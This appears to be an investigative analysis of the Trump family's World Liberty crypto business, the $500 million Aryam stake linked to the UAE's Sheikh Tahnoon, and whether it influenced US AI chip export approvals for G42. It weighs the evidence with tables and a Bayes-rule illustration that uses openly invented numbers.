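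World Liberty wanted to raise $300 million by selling tokens but had sold only $2.7 million by the end of October, according to a New York Times investigation collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. After Trump won, buyers came from Singapore, Hong Kong, the UAE and elsewhere, and sales eventually passed $550 million. American law bars foreigners from giving to a presidential inauguration, but they could legally buy the token. A strategist at one Hong Kong firm told the newspaper that supporting the inauguration was the main reason for buying it.

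According to *Conflict Coin*, Everson's 2026 analysis for the advocacy group Public Citizen, a Trump family company called DT Marks Defi is entitled to 75 percent of the proceeds from World Liberty's token sales, after some deductions. A separate holding company, WLF Holdco, receives World Liberty's other income.

### The sale to Aryam Investment 1

Trump named Witkoff his envoy in November 2024. Witkoff then traveled to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Sheikh Tahnoon, according to Senate Banking Democrats, whose account follows the Wall Street Journal's. About a week after the trip, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi.

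On January 16, 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty. The Journal reported that Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). Two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed for the buyer. Both also hold senior posts at G42, according to Weiss's *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026).

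Aryam paid half of the price, $250 million, up front. The Journal reported that about $187 million of it went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. That left at most $32 million for everyone else, including the company itself, so the deal was mainly a sale by the founders and did little, if anything, to fund new products.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment, according to Senate Banking Democrats. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while continuing to work for G42. Larkin listed the advisory role on his LinkedIn profile.

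World Liberty did not publicly disclose its new co-owner. In April 2025 its website still listed a Trump company as the owner of 60 percent of the business, according to the Times. That cannot have been true once Aryam held 49 percent, so either the transfer was incomplete or the website was out of date. When Fortune asked Eric Trump that May whether G42 was an investor, he declined to name the investors but called some of them "pretty meaningful".

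The Journal revealed the sale on January 31, 2026, and a World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed it to Fortune. The deal had been secret for 380 days, during which the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, agreed on the Abu Dhabi campus and approved 35,000 chips for G42. Members of Congress who questioned those decisions did not know that the chairman of G42 had bought into the president's company.

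### What World Liberty told a court

A lawsuit later produced a written record of part of the ownership chain. Justin Sun, a Chinese billionaire who bought $75 million of WLFI tokens in late 2024 and early 2025, sued World Liberty in federal court. World Liberty wanted the judge to rule that the court had no jurisdiction. Federal courts generally cannot hear an ordinary business dispute with foreigners on both sides, and for this purpose a limited liability company has the citizenship of all its owners. World Liberty could therefore help its case by showing that it had foreign owners.

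In August 2026, World Liberty's lawyers filed a list of 22 more people and entities in the ownership chain, according to *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter hostile to the company. The list includes the president's revocable trust, the trusts of Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump, Barron Trump, both Witkoff sons, and two investment vehicles that lead to the UAE. The filing gives no percentages, so it supports the Journal's account of who the owners are but not of the price or the split. Sun has asked the judge to penalize World Liberty, arguing that its lawyers should have disclosed the Emirati owners earlier. World Liberty denies wrongdoing.

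A second filing, the president's financial disclosure for 2025, closely fits the Journal's numbers. In it, he reported that DT Marks Defi owns 38.25 percent of WLF Holdco, which is exactly 75 percent of 51 percent. A family that owned three-quarters of the company would have that share left if Aryam took 49 percent and every founder gave up the same proportion of their stake.

### Was $500 million a reasonable price?

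Aryam's price of $500 million for 49 percent valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion, before the company had released any product except its token. If the stake is in WLF Holdco, it did not include revenue from token sales, which was almost all of World Liberty's revenue. Senate Banking Democrats called the terms "uniquely favorable to the Trump family".

Investors sometimes pay this much for a company without products, and an incoming president's name is valuable in a business that depends on publicity. The purchase also looks better in hindsight. In March 2025 World Liberty announced USD1, a stablecoin, which is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer keeps dollars and government money market funds in reserve and earns interest on them. By April 2026, $4.25 billion of USD1 was in circulation. At 4 percent, reserves of that size earn $170 million a year.

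If Aryam is entitled to 49 percent of that interest, its share is $83 million a year, almost 17 percent of the purchase price, before costs such as the rewards World Liberty and Binance have offered to attract holders. *The Trump Family Made a Foreign National Security Adviser a Partner* (WLFireside, 2026) reports that the same 51/49 split applies to the trust bank World Liberty plans to build around USD1. But much of USD1's growth came from a single order from another company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

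### How MGX paid Binance

MGX announced in March 2025 that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On May 1, World Liberty said that MGX would pay in USD1. The payment works as follows:

1. MGX gives $2 billion in ordinary money to the issuer of USD1 and receives 2 billion tokens.
2. The issuer puts the money into its reserves.
3. MGX hands the tokens to Binance in exchange for its stake.
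4. Binance holds the tokens, spends them or exchanges them for dollars. The issuer collects interest on the reserves until someone exchanges the tokens.

MGX was buying part of Binance with the $2 billion, though critics and journalists sometimes describe the deal as an Emirati investment in World Liberty. World Liberty's stablecoin business took the money and promised to repay it, much as a bank takes a deposit. Everson likens the arrangement to an interest-free loan because the tokens pay their holder nothing by default.

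The Trump family receives a share of the interest on the reserves. Bloomberg estimated that at a yield of 4 percent the reserves would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trumps would get about $30 million. That is consistent with a 38.25 percent share, which the table also applies to other yields. The table assumes that Aryam owns 49 percent of the stablecoin business. All figures are before expenses.

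| USD1 in circulation | Yield | Interest per year | Trump family, 38.25% | Aryam, 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (the MGX payment) | 3% | $60 million | $23 million | $29 million |
| $2 billion | 4% | $80 million | $31 million | $39 million |
| $2 billion | 5% | $100 million | $38 million | $49 million |
| $4.25 billion (April 2026 total) | 4% | $170 million | $65 million | $83 million |

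The president owns 70 percent of DT Marks Defi, so his part of the $31 million would be about $21 million a year. If Aryam's share is right, Sheikh Tahnoon's side earns more from the payment than the Trumps do. That gives MGX an ordinary commercial reason to use USD1, but also means the Trumps make money whenever Sheikh Tahnoon steers business to the company they own together.

At $31 million a year, the interest would take about six years to match the $187 million from the sale of the stake. But the payment also made USD1 a serious product. Its total value rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, according to Senate Banking Democrats. Binance's wallets still held more than $2 billion in USD1 in July 2025, and by April 2026 Binance and its customers held 84 percent of all USD1.

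It is not clear who chose the token. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX made the decision and that Binance gave World Liberty no special treatment, but PBS News reported that Binance had pushed for payment in USD1. The answer matters because Binance loses the interest, which it could have earned by taking dollars and investing them itself, while MGX loses none. If Binance wanted USD1, the favor looks more like Binance's than the Emiratis'. Binance had its own business before the administration. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, was then seeking a pardon for a money-laundering offense, and Trump granted it that October.

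### What the president reported earning

The Office of Government Ethics released Trump's annual disclosure for 2025 on June 30, 2026. In a letter to the president posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren put his crypto income for the year at roughly $1.4 billion, more than twice his entire 2024 income. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted nearly $1.2 billion. Both figures are mostly revenue, not profit, and they depend on which of his companies are counted.

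Most of this money did not come from the deals with Sheikh Tahnoon. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest item, more than $635 million, came from licensing Trump's name for a collectible "memecoin". World Liberty paid Trump's companies about $800 million, according to *Trump made over $1.4 billion in 2025, led by crypto ventures* (Sobhan, 2026). More than $520 million of that came from selling tokens. The rest, up to $280 million, is large enough to include the $187 million the Journal reported. If it does, Aryam's first payment was about 13 percent of the president's crypto income for the year.

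The disclosure does not name the people who bought the tokens, although World Liberty says it checks who its buyers are. The phrase "value not readily ascertainable" appears in it more than 100 times, according to the crypto researcher Molly White. The president does not have to report his 2026 income until May 15, 2027, so if Aryam paid some of its remaining $250 million in 2026, the public may not learn of it from him until then. Warren asked him in July to publish an update immediately.

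Estimates of the family's paper wealth are less reliable. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cited a value of $3.8 billion for the family's founder tokens. The Trumps and their affiliates received 22.5 billion WLFI tokens, which would have been worth $1.8 billion at the April 21, 2026 price of just under 8 cents. The family apparently could not sell them then, and Forbes valued the president's own share at only $175 million.

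### Steve Witkoff's interests

Witkoff's interests overlapped with the chip negotiations more directly than any other official's. He backed chip access for the UAE while his family was completing its crypto deal with Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, according to September 2025 New York Times reporting summarized by Business Standard (2025). The article also reports that the overlap worried some of the administration's staff.

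He no longer appears to own a stake in World Liberty. A White House official told the Times that he sold it to his sons in January 2026, according to Everson. The sale came two months after the administration approved chips for G42, so it could not have removed his conflict during the 2025 decisions. Selling to his sons, one of whom runs the company, was also a weaker remedy than selling to a stranger, because most parents care how much money their children make.

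Witkoff disclosed $106.9 million in 2025 distributions from his holding company, according to WLFireside's *State of WLFI* (2026) for September 10. The holding company's interests included World Liberty and the company behind USD1, but the form does not show how much came from either. Witkoff is a billionaire with large property holdings, so much of that income may have nothing to do with crypto. The same newsletter reported in April, in *The Form They Wouldn’t Sign* (2026), that the Office of Government Ethics had not certified his previous disclosure. The White House says that he has fully divested from World Liberty.

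### Other Gulf ties

Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, runs the investment firm Affinity Partners. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had committed $2 billion to it. At the reported annual fee of 1.25 percent, that commitment alone would bring in $25 million a year. Kushner said in late 2024 that the Qatar Investment Authority and Lunate, the Abu Dhabi firm that took over G42's China fund, had added $1.5 billion.

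Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the Saudi fund, also wants chips for Humain. But the Saudis invested when Trump was out of office, and Kushner's known diplomatic work has concerned wars more than chips. Kushner is exempt from the usual disclosure rules, according to PBS. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Robert Garcia, both Democrats, asked the White House in March 2026 about his potential conflicts. Kushner has described what critics call conflicts of interest as experience and trusted relationships.

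The Trump Organization, the family's property company, licenses its name for buildings in Jeddah and Dubai to Dar Global, a developer controlled by a Saudi company. Dar Global and a state-owned Qatari developer announced a Trump-branded golf resort in Qatar in April 2025, two weeks before the president visited the country. The Trump Organization says its agreement is with Dar Global, not the Qatari government. The president's disclosure shows tens of millions of dollars from all overseas property and licensing, according to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws*, so the Gulf deals are probably worth much less to him than World Liberty.

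Qatar also gave the United States a Boeing 747 to use as the presidential plane, and the Defense Department accepted it in May 2025. News reports valued it at about $400 million. Both governments acknowledge the gift. It went to the government, not to Trump, but he has said that it will go to his presidential library after he leaves office and that he would not fly on it then.

### The critics' case

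In June 2026, Senator Warren's Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee published a list of ten policy steps that helped the UAE between the inauguration and February 2026. Five concern chips, including the end of the Diffusion Rule and the approval for G42. Others are unrelated to AI. The Treasury began a faster security review for trusted foreign investors, the State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale, and MGX obtained 15 percent of TikTok's American business. The staff say the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The list does not include the rule that freed G42 from licensing in July.

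The list does not show that anyone traded a decision for money, and the staff do not claim to have proof of it. Its strength is the number of times the administration decided in the UAE's favor while the president's family was in business with the UAE's national security adviser. But a government with such broad ties to Washington would have received many favorable decisions under any president, which weakens the case.

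Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a narrower argument in a February 2026 letter published by the committee's Democrats. Whatever one thinks of AI cooperation with the UAE, he wrote, the law does not let anyone seek changes in foreign policy by paying officials or entities associated with them. His argument does not depend on whether the chip sales were wise. He sent the letter to the federal prosecutor in Delaware because one of the Aryam companies is registered there.

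Khanna overstated the family's stake when he described World Liberty as majority-owned by the Trumps. They own 38.25 percent, less than Aryam. The correction hardly helps the president, because it means his family's largest partner is also the company's largest known shareholder.

House Oversight Democrats used the strongest language. Their *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) accused the administration of running a "digital kickback scheme" and said that a foreign government had given World Liberty enormous sums and then received chips. It was published eleven days before the Journal revealed the Aryam sale, when the known transaction was MGX's purchase of USD1 with money that World Liberty's stablecoin business has to repay. The accusation fits the Aryam payment much better.

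Public Citizen worries most that foreign governments could earn money for the president's company without outsiders knowing. A government that books rooms in a Trump hotel should leave a paper trail, but one that buys USD1 on Binance might not, even though the purchase earns the company interest. Binance had to leave the American market under a 2023 settlement, so nearly all the people who hold USD1 there should be foreign. Everson does not show that any government besides the UAE has done this, but he argues that nobody could tell if one had.

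On October 22, 2026, Circle shareholder J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump, World Liberty, its holding company and Witkoff on Circle's behalf. He claims that the two Emirati deals violated the constitutional ban on foreign payments to officeholders and took business from Circle, which issues the rival stablecoin USDC. He wants the defendants to give up their gains and the president to reveal any other crypto payments from abroad. FintecDaily pointed out that one large order for USD1 does not by itself prove that Circle lost anything.

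### The replies

The president says he was not involved. On February 2, 2026, two days after the Journal's story, he told reporters in the Oval Office, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). In a CBS interview on November 8, he agreed that he co-owns World Liberty but again said he knew nothing about it. Asked why he had not sold his interest, he replied, "How do you divest from cash?", according to Raw Story's *Trump cornered on '60 Minutes' over family business interests* (2026).

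His denial may be true of 2025, because his son negotiated the sale and the company kept it secret. But it cannot be true of the July 2026 rule. By then newspapers had reported the sale and reporters had asked him about it in person, and ten days before the rule the government had published a disclosure that listed his share of the company. His answer about cash is irrelevant because, although he cannot undo the payments his companies have received, he still has a stake that he could sell.

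White House officials defend the president mainly by pointing to how he holds his assets. Anna Kelly, a spokesperson, told Fortune that they are in a trust managed by his children and that there are no conflicts of interest. The trust keeps him out of daily management. But according to Everson, it is revocable, Donald Trump Jr. is its only trustee, and the president is its only beneficiary. He gets the same money he would get without it, and he knows what it owns. A blind trust would have been a better answer because its independent manager can sell the assets without telling the owner.

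The White House counsel, David Warrington, said that the president has no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, and that Witkoff follows the ethics rules and stays out of official matters that could affect his financial interests (The Philadelphia Inquirer, February 2026). The Times reported that Witkoff supported chips for the UAE, which is consistent with Warrington's statement only if those chips could not affect Witkoff's interests. The White House could argue that G42's imports do not affect World Liberty's profits, but critics would answer that Sheikh Tahnoon's goodwill helps those profits a great deal.

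World Liberty calls any link between the sale and the chip decisions "100% false". Its spokesperson told Fortune that a private American company raising capital should not have to meet a standard that applies to no other. That argument fits a company that sells shares to pay for its growth, but about 87 percent of the first payment in this sale reportedly went to the families of the president and his envoy. Unlike most private companies, World Liberty also has founders who can influence its investors' export licenses.

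David Wachsman, another spokesman, told the Times in April 2025 that no investor or partner had ever asked for political favoritism. He later told The Daily Beast that the president's official actions have no connection with World Liberty's business and that Binance is not an investor in it. The claim about favoritism is plausible but proves little, because Sheikh Tahnoon could ask for chips openly as the UAE's national security adviser and had no need to go through a crypto company.

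In late November 2026, World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and from January 2027 their committees can subpoena the Aryam contract and the payment records. Those documents should show who ultimately owns Aryam, what it expected to receive for its share of a company with almost nothing to sell, and whether it has paid the second $250 million.

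## Did private payments change the decisions?

Critics of the World Liberty deal often make three claims at once, and each needs different evidence. The exchange claim is that Sheikh Tahnoon's side paid the Trump and Witkoff families in return for chips. The goodwill claim is that nobody struck a bargain, but the money made officials friendlier to the UAE. The trust claim is that the public cannot rely on the approvals, whatever caused them, because the president had a stake in the same company as Tahnoon, who wanted the chips.

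Each of these claims could be true without the others. An official who takes money for a decision he would have made anyway has still taken a bribe, so the exchange claim could be true even if the payment changed nothing. Goodwill could change a close decision even if no one discussed chips and crypto together. The trust claim could be true even if the sales were excellent policy.

Critics often shift from one of these claims to another. In an article about the deal, staff at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress (2026) write that Trump appears to have "effectively allowed the highest bidder to purchase access" to AI chips, which is the exchange claim. They conclude that Americans "must question" whose interests the policy serves, which is the trust claim and is much easier to support.

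### The ten actions

In June 2026, Senate Banking Democrats listed ten actions that benefited the UAE, the most complete attempt so far to find a pattern. The table gives another possible explanation for each action.

| Date | Action | Concerns chips? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Security clearance for G42's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras | Indirectly | The American company needed clearance before it could go public |
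| May 8, 2025 | Faster security review for trusted foreign investors | No | The program was not only for the UAE |
| May 13, 2025 | End of the Diffusion Rule | Yes | About 150 countries escaped the same ceilings |
| May 13, 2025 | $1.4 billion arms sale | No | Washington has armed the UAE for decades |
| May 14, 2025 | Preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year | Yes | Emirati investment promises and a presidential visit |
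| May 29, 2025 | Regulators drop their lawsuit against Binance | No | They were dropping most of their crypto cases |
| October 22, 2025 | Pardon for Binance's founder | No | Binance had its own reasons to seek it, and Trump favored the crypto industry |
| November 19, 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | Yes | Humain got the same number that day |
| January 22, 2026 | MGX gets 15 percent of TikTok's American business | No | The sale needed rich buyers, and American firms got stakes too |
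| February 23, 2026 | G42 announces its compute assurance framework | Indirectly | The company acted, not the government |

Only three of the ten decisions directly concern chip exports. Of these, the end of the Diffusion Rule is the weakest evidence that payments mattered. The capped tier included India, Mexico, Israel and Switzerland as well as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Nvidia and Microsoft had campaigned against the caps. The UAE gained more than most because few other countries planned to buy on its scale, but a president who wanted to reward only the UAE could have moved it up a tier.

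The two indirect items are even weaker evidence. G42's clearance to invest in Cerebras had been under review since the Biden administration. The February 2026 item gave G42 no chips. It was a statement of G42's "intent to develop and implement" a framework, as The National (2026) reported, though critics can fairly complain that the State Department welcomed it.

The preliminary agreement of May 2025 is the hardest decision to explain without the private payments. It was specific to the UAE, very large, and set aside a fifth of the chips for a company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

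The staff also counted only the UAE's successes. A fair test would include the times it did not get what it wanted. In 2025 the UAE failed to win approval for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build a factory there, and it waited six months for G42's first chips. Even the July 2026 rule, which came after the list, gave G42 only nine months of license-free access and called for it to become an American company.

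### The fight over the May 2025 agreement

The New York Times reviewed correspondence and interviewed more than 75 people for its September 2025 investigation into how the agreement came about. World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment* reprints it in full.

The reporters found that several administration officials had wanted tighter rules. David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, promoted an "America First" chip plan that would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April 2025, President Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after meeting for about 30 minutes with the activist Laura Loomer. Loomer said she objected to Feith partly because of his father's political views, and not because of chips.

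David Sacks then became a key figure in the talks. From late April he argued in meetings that sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited if the safeguards were adequate. In early May officials received a new proposal by email that raised the UAE's allotment from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. Several senior officials tried to block or toughen it. They wanted the UAE to promise at the start to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that more demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could settle security later. Steve Witkoff told senior colleagues that they had to finish before the president's Gulf trip, according to two people familiar with the matter.

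The White House says Witkoff "did not participate" in the chip negotiations. But according to The New York Times (2025), it did not dispute that he had discussed the deal in White House meetings and pushed colleagues to complete it.

This dissent shows that the agreement was contested. A friendly envoy whom the president listened to could have made a difference in a close fight, but could have added little if every adviser had agreed from the start. The dissenters lost on the point that worried advocates of tighter limits. Even after the July 2026 rule, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

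The reporting is weaker evidence of an exchange. Feith's removal helped the UAE more than almost anything else that spring, yet nobody has shown that Emirati money had anything to do with it. Sacks had his own reason to favor the deal, since he believed, like many technology executives, that American chips should power data centers everywhere. He also had possible conflicts of interest outside World Liberty. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was an early investor in his firm, Craft Ventures, though a spokeswoman called its contribution a tiny percentage of the firm's funds. Craft also backed BitGo, the company that would store the reserves behind World Liberty's stablecoin. The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver on March 31, 2025, and said he had no financial interest in the chip deal.

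The New York Times examined the chip deal and MGX's $2 billion payment to Binance and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. It published more than four months before the Wall Street Journal revealed the Aryam purchase, which put far more money directly into the families' hands, so its finding does not rule out a link between that purchase and the chips.

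### What the timing can show

Aryam bought its stake four days before the inauguration, so every decision of Trump's second term came after it, including those that hurt the UAE. The order of events is therefore almost no evidence that the purchase changed any of them.

A shorter gap between a private deal and a government decision could be stronger evidence that the two were connected. World Liberty announced its stablecoin on March 25, 2025, days after Sheikh Tahnoon had dinner with the president at the White House. It announced MGX's use of the coin on May 1, and the proposal for 500,000 chips reached officials within about two weeks of that announcement. But the president's trip was a deadline for both governments, and Sacks had begun pressing for larger sales before May 1. An MGX spokeswoman said the firm had compared several stablecoins and chosen USD1 for business and compliance reasons.

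The origin of the stake is also in dispute. A person briefed on Witkoff's December 2024 trip to the UAE told the Times that Witkoff met Sheikh Tahnoon around then, but the White House denies it.

Sheikh Tahnoon probably did not need to pay for access. He is a national security adviser with influence over about $1.5 trillion, and cabinet members and technology executives came to see him in March 2025. Emirati investors had also put money into a New York hotel owned by Witkoff's company in 2013 and 2019, long before World Liberty existed. If the stake bought anything, it was more likely goodwill, which could have made the president less inclined to listen to the officials who objected.

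### What the UAE could expect under Biden

The Biden administration had already begun, reluctantly, to allow sales to the Gulf. In 2024 it let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the UAE if G42 cut its ties to Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, Fortune reported. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, recalled telling Sheikh Tahnoon that he had to choose between the United States and China because he could not share technology with both. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, treats Trump's Gulf deals as part of a longer trajectory that began with this cooperation.

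The Biden administration also approved chip exports to the UAE, but on a much smaller scale. Microsoft says its earlier licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips there, or about 2,700 GB300s by BIS's processing measure. G42's approval in November 2025 was for up to 35,000 chips, 13 times as many, and the reported yearly quota in the May agreement was about 185 times as many. The chips approved under Biden also went to an American operator. But G42's November approval was well below the roughly 127,000 chips it could have sought under Biden's Diffusion Rule. Its reported share of the May agreement, 100,000 chips a year, would have passed that total in the second year.

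Without World Liberty, the Trump administration would probably still have allowed a lot of chip sales. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* noted that it loosened restrictions on some chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for a share of the revenue. It also eased the rules for H200 sales there in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Since the administration was willing to do this for China, the main target of the controls, it needed no private reason to sell to the UAE.

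The Center for American Progress cites the January rule as evidence that the administration did the UAE a favor, but the rule covered China and Macau. The think tank also says that earlier controls strictly prohibited sales of high-end processors to the UAE, but those controls required licenses.

There is some evidence on the other side. The Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported in early November that Microsoft's shipments would go ahead despite Trump's statement that the best chips would not leave the United States. Sixteen days after the report, the Commerce Department approved GB300s for G42. Sales to the Gulf were therefore likely under Trump, but he had not committed to selling Abu Dhabi the best chips in any quantity.

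### Saudi Arabia as a comparison

No Saudi investor is known to own part of World Liberty, the president's crypto company, yet on November 19, 2025 the Saudi company Humain got approval for as many chips as G42. An approval of that size evidently did not require a stake in World Liberty.

But Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison because it has its own ties to the president's family, through Jared Kushner's firm and the Trump Organization's licensing deals. The Times found that the Saudi Public Investment Fund had also invested in Craft Ventures. Qatar has the same problem, since its sovereign fund also invested with Kushner. A clean comparison would need a rich, friendly government with big plans for AI and no money in an official's family business, and none of the three Gulf buyers meets those conditions.

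The US also treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE less equally outside November. The 18,000 chips that Nvidia announced for Humain in May 2025 were a small fraction of the UAE's reported quota, and in July 2026 BIS ended the license requirement for G42 but not for Humain. The war with Iran is the main rival explanation for that difference. The UAE took part in dozens of air strikes, according to 金融界's *帮美国打伊朗，换来AI芯片“绿灯”！阿联酋与特朗普家族的利益交换浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

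The war is a good explanation for upgrading the country's status, but it does little to explain why BIS also promised to review applications involving MGX favorably. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the rule contained no evidence that the dealings with World Liberty had influenced it. That is true, but no agency would admit such an influence in the Federal Register. The promise about MGX needs an explanation from whoever wrote it more than any other decision on chips does.

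### The six-month wait

The chips were slow to reach the UAE. The main reported reason was that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to complete its promised American investments before he approved Nvidia's licenses, which frustrated Jensen Huang and several administration officials, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware. If that account is right, Lutnick was enforcing the public deal, which he would have had little reason to do if he were carrying out a private deal to trade chips for money. He may not have known about the stake, though, because World Liberty kept it secret.

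The delay had causes beyond the UAE. Reuters found in 2025 that turmoil had nearly paralyzed BIS and stalled thousands of license applications, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*. Al-Monitor's *Why the Nvidia-UAE chip deal has stalled* (2025) attributes the stall to regulatory and logistical hurdles. The early licenses under the May agreement went to American customers such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025).

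This history is evidence against a bargain with a promised delivery date, but much weaker evidence against the payments having created goodwill. A grateful president could favor a large sale in May and still leave the paperwork to an agency that was losing staff.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps show how much these findings should change anyone's mind. It takes the odds that a claim was true before the new evidence and multiplies them by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

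Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that the exchange claim is true. All the numbers in this example are invented, so the results are not estimates of anyone's guilt.

Suppose the UAE had a 95 percent chance of getting the chips if there was an exchange, and an 80 percent chance if there was not, because the administration wanted to sell anyway. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so the approvals raise the probability of an exchange only from 10 to 12 percent. If the chance without an exchange was only 10 percent, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises from 10 to 51 percent. People who read the same timeline very differently may therefore disagree mostly about what Trump would have done without the payment.

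The next table continues from the 12 percent, applying one finding after another.

| Finding | Chance if there was an exchange | Chance if there was not | Probability of an exchange afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain got the same approval | 50% | 70% | 9% |
| G42 waited six months | 40% | 60% | 6% |
| Officials overrode dissent while Witkoff pushed for a quick deal | 60% | 30% | 11% |

Under these assumptions, the public evidence barely changes the probability. The multiplication assumes that the findings are independent, which is not quite true, because the same decision ended G42's wait and gave Humain its chips.

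Documents could do much more. Starting from 11 percent again each time:

| Possible discovery | Chance if there was an exchange | Chance if there was not | Probability of an exchange afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Aryam contract or a related message ties money to chips | 10% | 0.1% | 93% |
| A plan from before the stake already proposed large sales to the UAE | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| The full records never mention chips | 50% | 95% | 6% |

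A written link between the money and the chips would shift the odds most, by a factor of 100, because innocent businesspeople would almost never write one. Guilty people seldom would either, so complete records with no mention of chips would lower the probability without clearing anyone. An early plan to approve the exports would do more to weaken the goodwill claim, because it would suggest that the decision had been made before the UAE's money could affect it.

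### Records and testimony that could settle the claims

The Aryam contract is not public. Its most important part for the exchange claim is probably the schedule for the second $250 million. The claim would become very strong if that payment depended on an export decision or fell due just after one for no commercial reason, and weaker if Aryam had to pay on a fixed date whatever happened to the chips. Bank records would show whether and when the company paid. Messages between Eric Trump, Zach Witkoff and the two lieutenants of Sheikh Tahnoon who signed for Aryam could show what each side expected, and all four could testify.

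Investigators have begun asking for records, and some will be able to compel their release from January 2027. House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Donald Trump Jr. on November 18 to preserve everything relevant to his business dealings, including his role at World Liberty. *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Representative Jamie Raskin, who will chair the House Judiciary Committee, has named bribery and financial corruption among his top priorities. In November, Raskin wrote to four companies backed by Trump Jr.'s venture fund, asking for two years of their communications with the fund. None of the four is Emirati or makes chips. Trump Jr. and the fund deny wrongdoing.

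To test the goodwill claim, investigators would need the government's files. The drafts behind the early May 2025 email should show who raised the quota to 500,000 and what reasons they gave. Witkoff's calendar could settle whether he met Sheikh Tahnoon in December 2024. Feith could testify about what the National Security Council proposed before Trump fired him. Sacks and Witkoff could explain why they opposed tougher terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Witkoff's testimony in February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In July she asked for testimony from Lutnick and the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, who could say who wrote the sentence about MGX.

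Most of the evidence for the trust claim is already public. World Liberty has confirmed the sale to Aryam, and the president's financial disclosure lists his share of the company. Supporters of the chip sales can object that by this standard nobody could trust any decision favoring the UAE while Trump is in office, even one as widely supported as air defense during the war. That loss of trust is a drawback of the president keeping his stake.

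The most useful evidence for judging G42's November 2025 approval on its merits would be the license file, which should contain the security conditions and the recommendations of the State, Defense and Energy Departments. If career officials with no tie to World Liberty supported the approval on strict terms, the public would have a good reason to accept it despite the president's conflict of interest. If they objected and their superiors overruled them without a security reason, public distrust would be well founded. Investigators may find no such file for G42's purchases since July 2026, because BIS stopped requiring licenses for them.

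## What Gulf investment buys

Most Gulf money in American AI goes to companies, and no official's family receives it. The investments are legal, and the companies usually announce them. But the investments can affect chip policy if they change what those companies lobby for.

### The main holdings

MGX owns parts of three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. As of June 2026, these stakes gave the UAE more exposure to private AI companies than any other Gulf state had, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has invested in xAI.

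| Company | Gulf investor | Main dates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | First investment in 2024; co-led a round in March 2026 | Whole round: $122 billion |
| Anthropic | MGX | Rounds in February and May 2026; public offering in November | Paper gain of about $20 billion |
| Anthropic | QIA | Rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | Whole rounds: $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion |
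| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, QIA, Humain | MGX joined a round in January 2026 | Whole round: $20 billion |
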